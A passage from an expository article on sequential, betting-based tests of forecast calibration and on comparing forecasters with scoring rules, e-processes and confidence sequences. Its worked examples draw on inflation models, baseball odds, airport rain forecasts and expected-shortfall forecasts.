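The other five also use about 20 series on prices, money and interest rates. Three are Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast all the series jointly and differ in their prior assumptions. One is a dynamic factor model, which condenses the series into a few common factors, and one is a distributional random forest, a machine-learning method.

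The table gives the bettor's highest wealth for the one-month forecasts, with the p-value of a full-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in brackets. The test wasn't applicable to the empirical no-change forecast.

| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-change | 1,870 (0.158) | 1,210 (0.657) | 2.1 (0.198) |
| Rolling mean | 2 × 10^34 (0.000) | 3 × 10^7 (0.147) | 3 × 10^9 (0.021) |
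| Empirical no-change | 57 | 1.0 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Autoregressive | 18,200 (0.260) | 200 (0.517) | 1.4 (0.109) |
| Vector autoregression, Minnesota prior | 2 × 10^22 (0.381) | 1 × 10^15 (0.205) | 203 (0.871) |
| Vector autoregression, diffuse prior | 2 × 10^27 (0.395) | 3 × 10^22 (0.225) | 200 (0.864) |
| Vector autoregression, Normal-Wishart prior | 6 × 10^30 (0.307) | 5 × 10^29 (0.161) | 20,000 (0.966) |
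| Dynamic factor model | 97,000 (0.097) | 2 × 10^7 (0.815) | 1.4 (0.055) |
| Random forest | 5 × 10^14 (0.000) | 113 (0.004) | 1 × 10^7 (0.000) |

At the 1% level, where the wealth threshold is 100, the betting test rejects 21 of the 24 sets of forecasts to which both tests apply, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects four. Part of this difference is unrelated to sequential testing. The vector autoregressions failed because their distributions were too narrow, and Arnold and colleagues' simulations had already shown that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak against such errors.

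The rest of the difference comes from timing. In the United States, the evidence against the vector autoregressions built up mainly during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In the euro area, no evidence against them appeared until the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, when the bettor's wealth rose extremely fast. For the three-month forecasts with the Normal-Wishart prior, the test had rejected calibration by mid-2021. For the euro area's dynamic factor model, wealth stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about 10^7, because the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were too narrow. The model's histogram over the full sample is fairly flat.

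The American dynamic factor model resembles the wind forecasts for Schwerin. Its distributions were too wide in the 1990s, when most of the evidence against it accumulated, and too narrow in the early 2000s, when the bettor lost money by continuing to bet that they were too wide. The two errors roughly cancel in the full-sample histogram. (The p-value of 0.097 is from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.97, but neither figure would lead to rejection at the 5% level.)

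The results are harder to interpret at longer horizons. The highest average wealth must be compared with 299, 487 or 675, although the formal rule rejects slightly more easily because it averages the accounts' separate maxima. The euro area's vector autoregressions still fail by an enormous margin, with wealth of up to 3 × 10^79 at six months. The Swiss ones pass at three months but fail again at twelve. Each account in the twelve-month test bets only once a year, so the test has little power against milder errors. For the American no-change forecast at twelve months, wealth never exceeds 40, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.003. That p-value isn't reliable either, because it assumes independent values and forecasts twelve months ahead overlap.

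Grob and colleagues conclude that the no-change and autoregressive forecasts were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons. At one month this seems true only of Switzerland, since both models fail the calibration test at the 1% level in the United States and the euro area. Both were still far less overconfident than the vector autoregressions.

### What a pass leaves open

The euro area's empirical no-change forecast passed the one-month test, and the bettor's wealth never rose above its starting value. Yet inflation had the highest or lowest possible rank, relative to the previous 20 values, in 46% of months. With a calibrated ensemble of 20, this would happen in about 10% of months (2 in 21). The test missed the problem because its bets were wrong for this record. In Switzerland the same model was eventually rejected, but Grob and colleagues note that wealth responded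 only slowly to a severe problem.

Falling wealth isn't evidence of calibration either. In 2017 and 2018 the Swiss random forest's forecasts were biased, but the bettor still lost money because it had learned from earlier forecasts to expect ones that were too wide.

Small errors also take a long time to detect. Suppose the overconfident forecaster says 90% when the true probability is 88% instead of 80%. Even a bettor who knows the true probability needs about 1,425 days with a 90% forecast for average log wealth to reach log 20. If half of all days have such a forecast, this will take nearly eight years.

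Forecasts can pass every test based on the past values of u_t and still be wrong. Arnold and colleagues give an example in which each outcome is normally distributed around the previous one, with variance 1. The forecaster tosses a coin each day and announces an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted one unit up or down. The u_t are exactly uniform and independent because the upward and downward shifts balance. But a bettor who sees the forecast can tell which way the copy was shifted and make money by betting that the outcome will fall on the other side.

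## Comparing two forecasters

One calibrated forecaster can be much more useful than another. The lazy forecaster and the one who looks at yesterday's weather are both calibrated in the long run, but the second is more help to someone planning a picnic. To compare them, we need a measure that reflects both calibration and how well each forecaster identifies the days that are likely to be wet.

### Scoring rules

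A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best-known one for probabilities is the Brier score, (y − p)², where lower is better. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the scores are:

- 0.09 and 0.36 if it rains
- 0.49 and 0.16 if it stays dry

If the true probability of rain is 0.7, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. The Brier score is proper because its expected value is r(1 − r) + (p − r)² when the true probability is r, and this is smallest at p = r. The absolute error |y − p| is not proper. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while an exaggerated forecast of 100% has an expected absolute error of only 0.30.

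A few scores provide very little evidence about which forecaster is better. Choe and Ramdas list the forecasts that the website FiveThirtyEight and the Vegas bookmakers made for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. Their average Brier scores were 0.302 and 0.295, so the bookmakers did slightly better. But someone who forecast 50% before every game would have scored 0.25, which is better than both.

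### The running score difference

Suppose forecaster A announces p_t and forecaster B announces q_t. Let

d_t = (q_t − y_t)² − (p_t − y_t)²,

which is positive when A did better. Its conditional expectation, given everything known before the outcome, is

δ_t = (q_t − r_t)² − (p_t − r_t)².

Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

d_t − δ_t = 2(p_t − q_t)(y_t − r_t).

The factor 2(p_t − q_t) is known before the outcome, and y_t − r_t has mean zero given the past, so the sum of d_i − δ_i is a martingale. This sum is the chance part of the running error from the first section, with each day weighted by how much the forecasters disagree.

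The argument does not require the outcomes to be independent or the forecasters' relative skill to stay constant. It also works for other scoring rules, as long as the expected score differences are finite, because subtracting the conditional expectation from each difference leaves a mean of zero.

The quantity to estimate is A's average advantage so far,

Δ_t = (δ_1 + … + δ_t)/t,

and its natural estimate is the average of the observed differences d_i. In the town, the informed forecaster's expected advantage over the lazy one is 0.09 after a wet day and 0.04 after a dry one, which averages 0.06 in the long run.

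### Intervals and evidence

Differences in Brier scores lie between −1 and 1, so the normal mixture boundary applies with V_t = t. This is very wasteful when the forecasters mostly agree, because the differences are then much smaller than 1. Choe and Ramdas therefore prefer an empirical-Bernstein bound, whose clock is

V_t = sum of (d_i − average of earlier differences)².

Their confidence sequence is the average observed difference plus or minus u(V_t)/t, where u is a curved boundary that mixes over λ. For Brier scores the matching ψ is

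ψ(λ) = (−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4, for λ from 0 up to but not including 1/2.

The same ingredients give a direct measure of evidence that A is better:

E_t = exp(λ × [sum of d_i] − ψ(λ)V_t).

E_t is an e-process under the hypothesis that A has never been ahead on average. The argument is the same as for forecasts whose accumulated bias is never positive. A second e-process measures the evidence for B, and the 95% interval excludes zero once either e-process, mixed over λ, passes 40.

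*e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) uses this kind of confidence sequence to choose between forecasts of household electricity demand. It converts the limits into watts, which makes the size of one forecast's advantage over another easier to judge.

The method needs bounded scores. The logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is unbounded, and capping it makes it improper. For 0/1 outcomes, Choe and Ramdas instead use Robert Winkler's normalisation, which is bounded on one side and so gives a one-sided bound.

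They tested the intervals on 10,000 simulated rounds. The true probability was around 0.5 for the first 2,000 rounds and then jumped between about 0.8 and 0.2 every 2,000 rounds, so the better forecaster could become the worse one. An asymptotic fixed-time interval from Lai and co-authors (2011) was the narrowest, but the probability that it had missed the true average at least once rose far above 5% and was still rising at the end. The empirical-Bernstein intervals never missed in repeated runs. They were narrower than the Hoeffding-type intervals and slightly wider than an asymptotic confidence sequence.

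### Every round, or on average

The hypothesis that A is no better than B can be stated in two ways. Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that A is no better in any round (δ_t ≤ 0 for every t). Choe and Ramdas test the hypothesis that A is no better on average up to any time (Δ_t ≤ 0 for every t). The first implies the second, but the second can also hold when A is better in some rounds.

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.5 every day and the record starts on a Monday:

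| Days | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's expected advantage δ_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday to Saturday | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| Sunday | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.04 |

A is better every Sunday, so the every-round hypothesis is false. The on-average hypothesis is still true, because A falls 0.54 behind by each Saturday and recovers only 0.04 on Sunday.

Under the Brier score, A has the advantage exactly when r_t is closer to p_t than to q_t, so Henzi and Ziegel's test of the every-round hypothesis uses the midpoint (p_t + q_t)/2 as the odds for its bets. On Sundays the midpoint is 0.6. A bettor who knows that the true probability is 0.5 multiplies their wealth by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 if Sunday is dry and by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 if it is wet. Their average log wealth reaches log 20 after about 147 Sundays, or just under three years. The rejection is correct, but switching to A because of it would give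 worse forecasts on the other six days of the week.

The every-round hypothesis is most useful when one forecaster should be at least as good as the other all the time. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a data scientist who produces two sets of forecasts, one from a model with more features. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, which the new method must, at a minimum, beat in some situations. For two unrelated forecasters, such as a website and a bookmaker, hardly anyone believes the every-round hypothesis, so the on-average hypothesis is better to test.

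Testing the every-round hypothesis can be much faster than testing the on-average one when one forecaster is better every day. In the town, a bettor who backs the informed forecaster against the lazy one at midpoint odds needs about 87 days for average log wealth to reach log 20. The on-average e-process takes about 197 days, even with the best fixed λ.

When the ranking changes over time, the question is which forecaster is currently ahead on average. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for any number of forecasters. Its method maintains a set that, with probability at least 1 − α, contains all the best forecasters at all times. One simulation compares three forecasters: the first gets steadily worse, the second has a constant bias, and the third improves. The first is best on average up to round 153, the second from then until round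 549, and the third afterwards. In a study of wind-gust forecasts, some methods that had dropped out of the set later returned, which could not have happened under either of the other two hypotheses.

### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas compared five forecasters on all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas forecasts came from closing odds, rescaled so that the two teams' probabilities sum to 1. FiveThirtyEight's came from team ratings, adjusted for factors such as the starting pitcher and travel. The other three were simple baselines. One used each team's win percentage that season, starting from an adjusted figure for the previous season. Another always gave 50%, and the third applied the defensive forecasting algorithm described earlier to each team's results.

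The table shows how much worse than Vegas each forecaster's average Brier score was.

| Forecaster | 95% interval for the gap, in thousandths |
| --- | --- |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.61 to 2.65 |
| Season win percentage | 5.96 to 9.80 |
| Always 50% | 7.13 to 11.15 |
| Defensive forecasting | 9.05 to 13.92 |

Vegas beat all four other forecasters. The e-process for its advantage over FiveThirtyEight ended at 2,979, far above the threshold of 40. The gap between the two is small, but baseball games are hard to predict, so no forecaster has much room to improve on always saying 50%. That strategy scores 0.25, while Vegas scored about 0.241, based on the centre of the third interval. FiveThirtyEight's improvement over 0.25 was roughly four fifths of Vegas's.

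The defensive forecaster, whose algorithm is built to pass calibration tests, did worse than someone who said 50% every time.

This comparison depended on measuring the variance. After all 25,165 games, the empirical-Bernstein interval had a margin of about 0.001. A normal mixture boundary with V_t = t, tuned to V = 100, would have given a margin of about 0.023, which is too wide to separate Vegas from any of the other forecasters.

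The result describes the past decade and doesn't guarantee that Vegas will stay ahead. Choe and Ramdas point out that predicting this would require assuming that the future will resemble the past.

### Rain at four airports

Both pairs of researchers analysed forecasts of the probability of rain at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports. The data run from 2007 to the start of 2017. They used the first half for fitting and the second half for evaluation. Three statistical methods correct the same European ensemble. The first, isotonic regression, assumes little more than that higher ensemble forecasts mean a higher chance of rain. The second is a logistic model, which assumes a particular distribution and also uses the spread of the ensemble. The third is a simpler logistic model that ignores the spread.

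Henzi and Ziegel report the final wealth from their every-round bets beside the p-value of a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test of whether the average score difference is zero. Most comparisons lead to the same conclusion either way, but some do not:

| Forecast | Better average score | Worse average score | Final wealth | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brussels, 1 day ahead | isotonic, 0.107 | simpler logistic, 0.118 | over 100 | below 0.0001 |
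| Frankfurt, 1 day ahead | isotonic, 0.109 | simpler logistic, 0.114 | over 100 | 0.021 |
| Brussels, 3 days ahead | isotonic, 0.134 | simpler logistic, 0.136 | over 100 | 0.19 |
| Zurich, 5 days ahead | logistic, 0.156 | simpler logistic, 0.159 | 2.4 | 0.0002 |

The third row shows strong evidence that isotonic regression was sometimes better, but little evidence that it was better on average. In the fourth row, the betting test lacks power, partly because five-day forecasts overlap and the bettor has to split the money among five accounts.

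Choe and Ramdas applied their on-average method to the one-day forecasts, using 90% intervals. Isotonic regression was better than both logistic models in Brussels, and the full logistic model was better than the simpler one in Frankfurt and Zurich. They found no other significant differences. So in Frankfurt, the evidence for isotonic regression over the simpler logistic model is strong against the every-round hypothesis but insufficient against the on-average one.

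The result for Brussels also changed over time. The e-process favoured isotonic regression over the simpler model as early as 2012, did not favour it from late 2012 to late 2015, and favoured it again from 2016.

### The classical tests

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 that divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The standard error estimate allows for correlation between nearby rounds. In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a conditional version, which tests whether the information available at the time of forecasting could have predicted which forecaster would do better.

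| Test | Hypothesis | Main assumptions | Valid under daily checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diebold–Mariano | expected difference is zero | stationary differences, large sample | no |
| Giacomini–White | expected difference given the past is zero in every round | forecasters use a limited window of past data, dependence fades with time, large sample | no |
| Henzi and Ziegel | A is no better in any round | 0/1 outcomes | yes |
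| Choe and Ramdas | A is no better on average up to any time | bounded score differences | yes |

Stationarity means that the differences have the same statistical properties throughout the record. This is doubtful for forecasters who learn from their mistakes. The Giacomini–White test allows conditions to change, but it limits how much past data a forecaster can use, which rules out one who keeps using the whole record.

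Neither the Diebold–Mariano test nor the Giacomini–White test accounts for being repeated as forecasts accumulate, even when its assumptions hold. Choe and Ramdas simulated an optimist and a pessimist whose forecasts were always equally far from the truth. When they tested after every round, the probability of at least one false rejection passed 5% after roughly 100 rounds for Diebold–Mariano and roughly 1,000 for Giacomini–White, and it kept rising. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulation of 600 rounds, a t-test at the 5% level, run three times before the end and again at the end, had a false rejection rate of 12%.

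The classical tests have more power at a sample size fixed in advance, but the difference can be small. In a simulation by Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster gained an advantage only after about 7,000 rounds, and the p-values of all four methods then fell to zero at nearly the same time. This is a favourable example, because the advantage appeared abruptly and grew quickly. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the betting test had lower power than the Diebold–Mariano test, and the gap was wider for forecasts two or three rounds ahead.

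Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, compared the power of the Diebold–Mariano test and an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence on interval forecasts. At sample sizes where a test with known variance would have 80% power, the Diebold–Mariano test had 74% to 84% power and the confidence sequence had 12% to 38%. The confidence sequence needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many rounds to match the Diebold–Mariano test's power.

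### When misses are rare

Coelho also found a setting in which the Diebold–Mariano test goes wrong even if the tester looks only once. The usual score for a 99% interval is its width plus 200 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose A forecasts a temperature between 10 and 20 degrees every day and B forecasts between 9 and 21. On a day when both intervals contain the outcome, A is ahead by 2 points. If the temperature reaches 21.5 degrees, A scores 310 and B scores 112, which cancels the lead A gains over 99 such days.

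Until the first miss, A scores better by the same amount every day. The estimated variance is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test favours A however large the losses from later misses will be. The comparison depends on those misses, and 250 days of good 99% forecasts contain only two or three. The empirical-Bernstein bound allows for misses that have not yet happened because it uses the largest loss the two intervals permit, which is known each morning.

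In simulations where both forecasters had the same expected score, the Diebold–Mariano test should have favoured the narrower 99% interval in at most 2.5% of 250-round samples, but it did so in 12.0% with normal errors and 18.6% with heavy-tailed ones. Replacing the normal critical values with bootstrap values, computed by resampling the observed rounds, removed most of this excess. An asymptotic confidence sequence, which also relies on an estimated variance, wrongly excluded zero at some point in well over half of the 4,000-round runs. The empirical-Bernstein sequence did so in at most 0.1% of runs.

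Coelho then compared six forecasting methods on seven real series, including electricity prices and road traffic, which gave 105 pairs at each coverage level. For 80% intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test found a significant difference in 82% of pairs and the empirical-Bernstein sequence in 70%. For 99% intervals, the figures were 54% and 18%. The test and the sequence never favoured opposite forecasters. Coelho also repeated the comparisons on the first half of each series and checked whether the favoured forecaster did better in the second half. It did for all 149 of the empirical-Bernstein results, all of the Diebold–Mariano results for 80% intervals, and 90% of those for 99% intervals. This check is not fully independent, because each method's settings had been chosen using the whole series.

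The last comparisons are of forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on an investment's worst days, for seven stock indices. Regulators judge such forecasts over 250-day windows. For the worst 2.5% of days, when the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favoured the model that predicted smaller losses, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted it 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious model. The empirical-Bernstein method never reached a conclusion within a single window. Over the full records of 3,638 to 5,541 days, it showed for 48% of pairs that a model had been worse than the other on the days when it predicted smaller losses. No valid test can show that the model predicting smaller losses was better without assuming something about how large losses can get, because one extremely rare and large loss could reverse the ranking.
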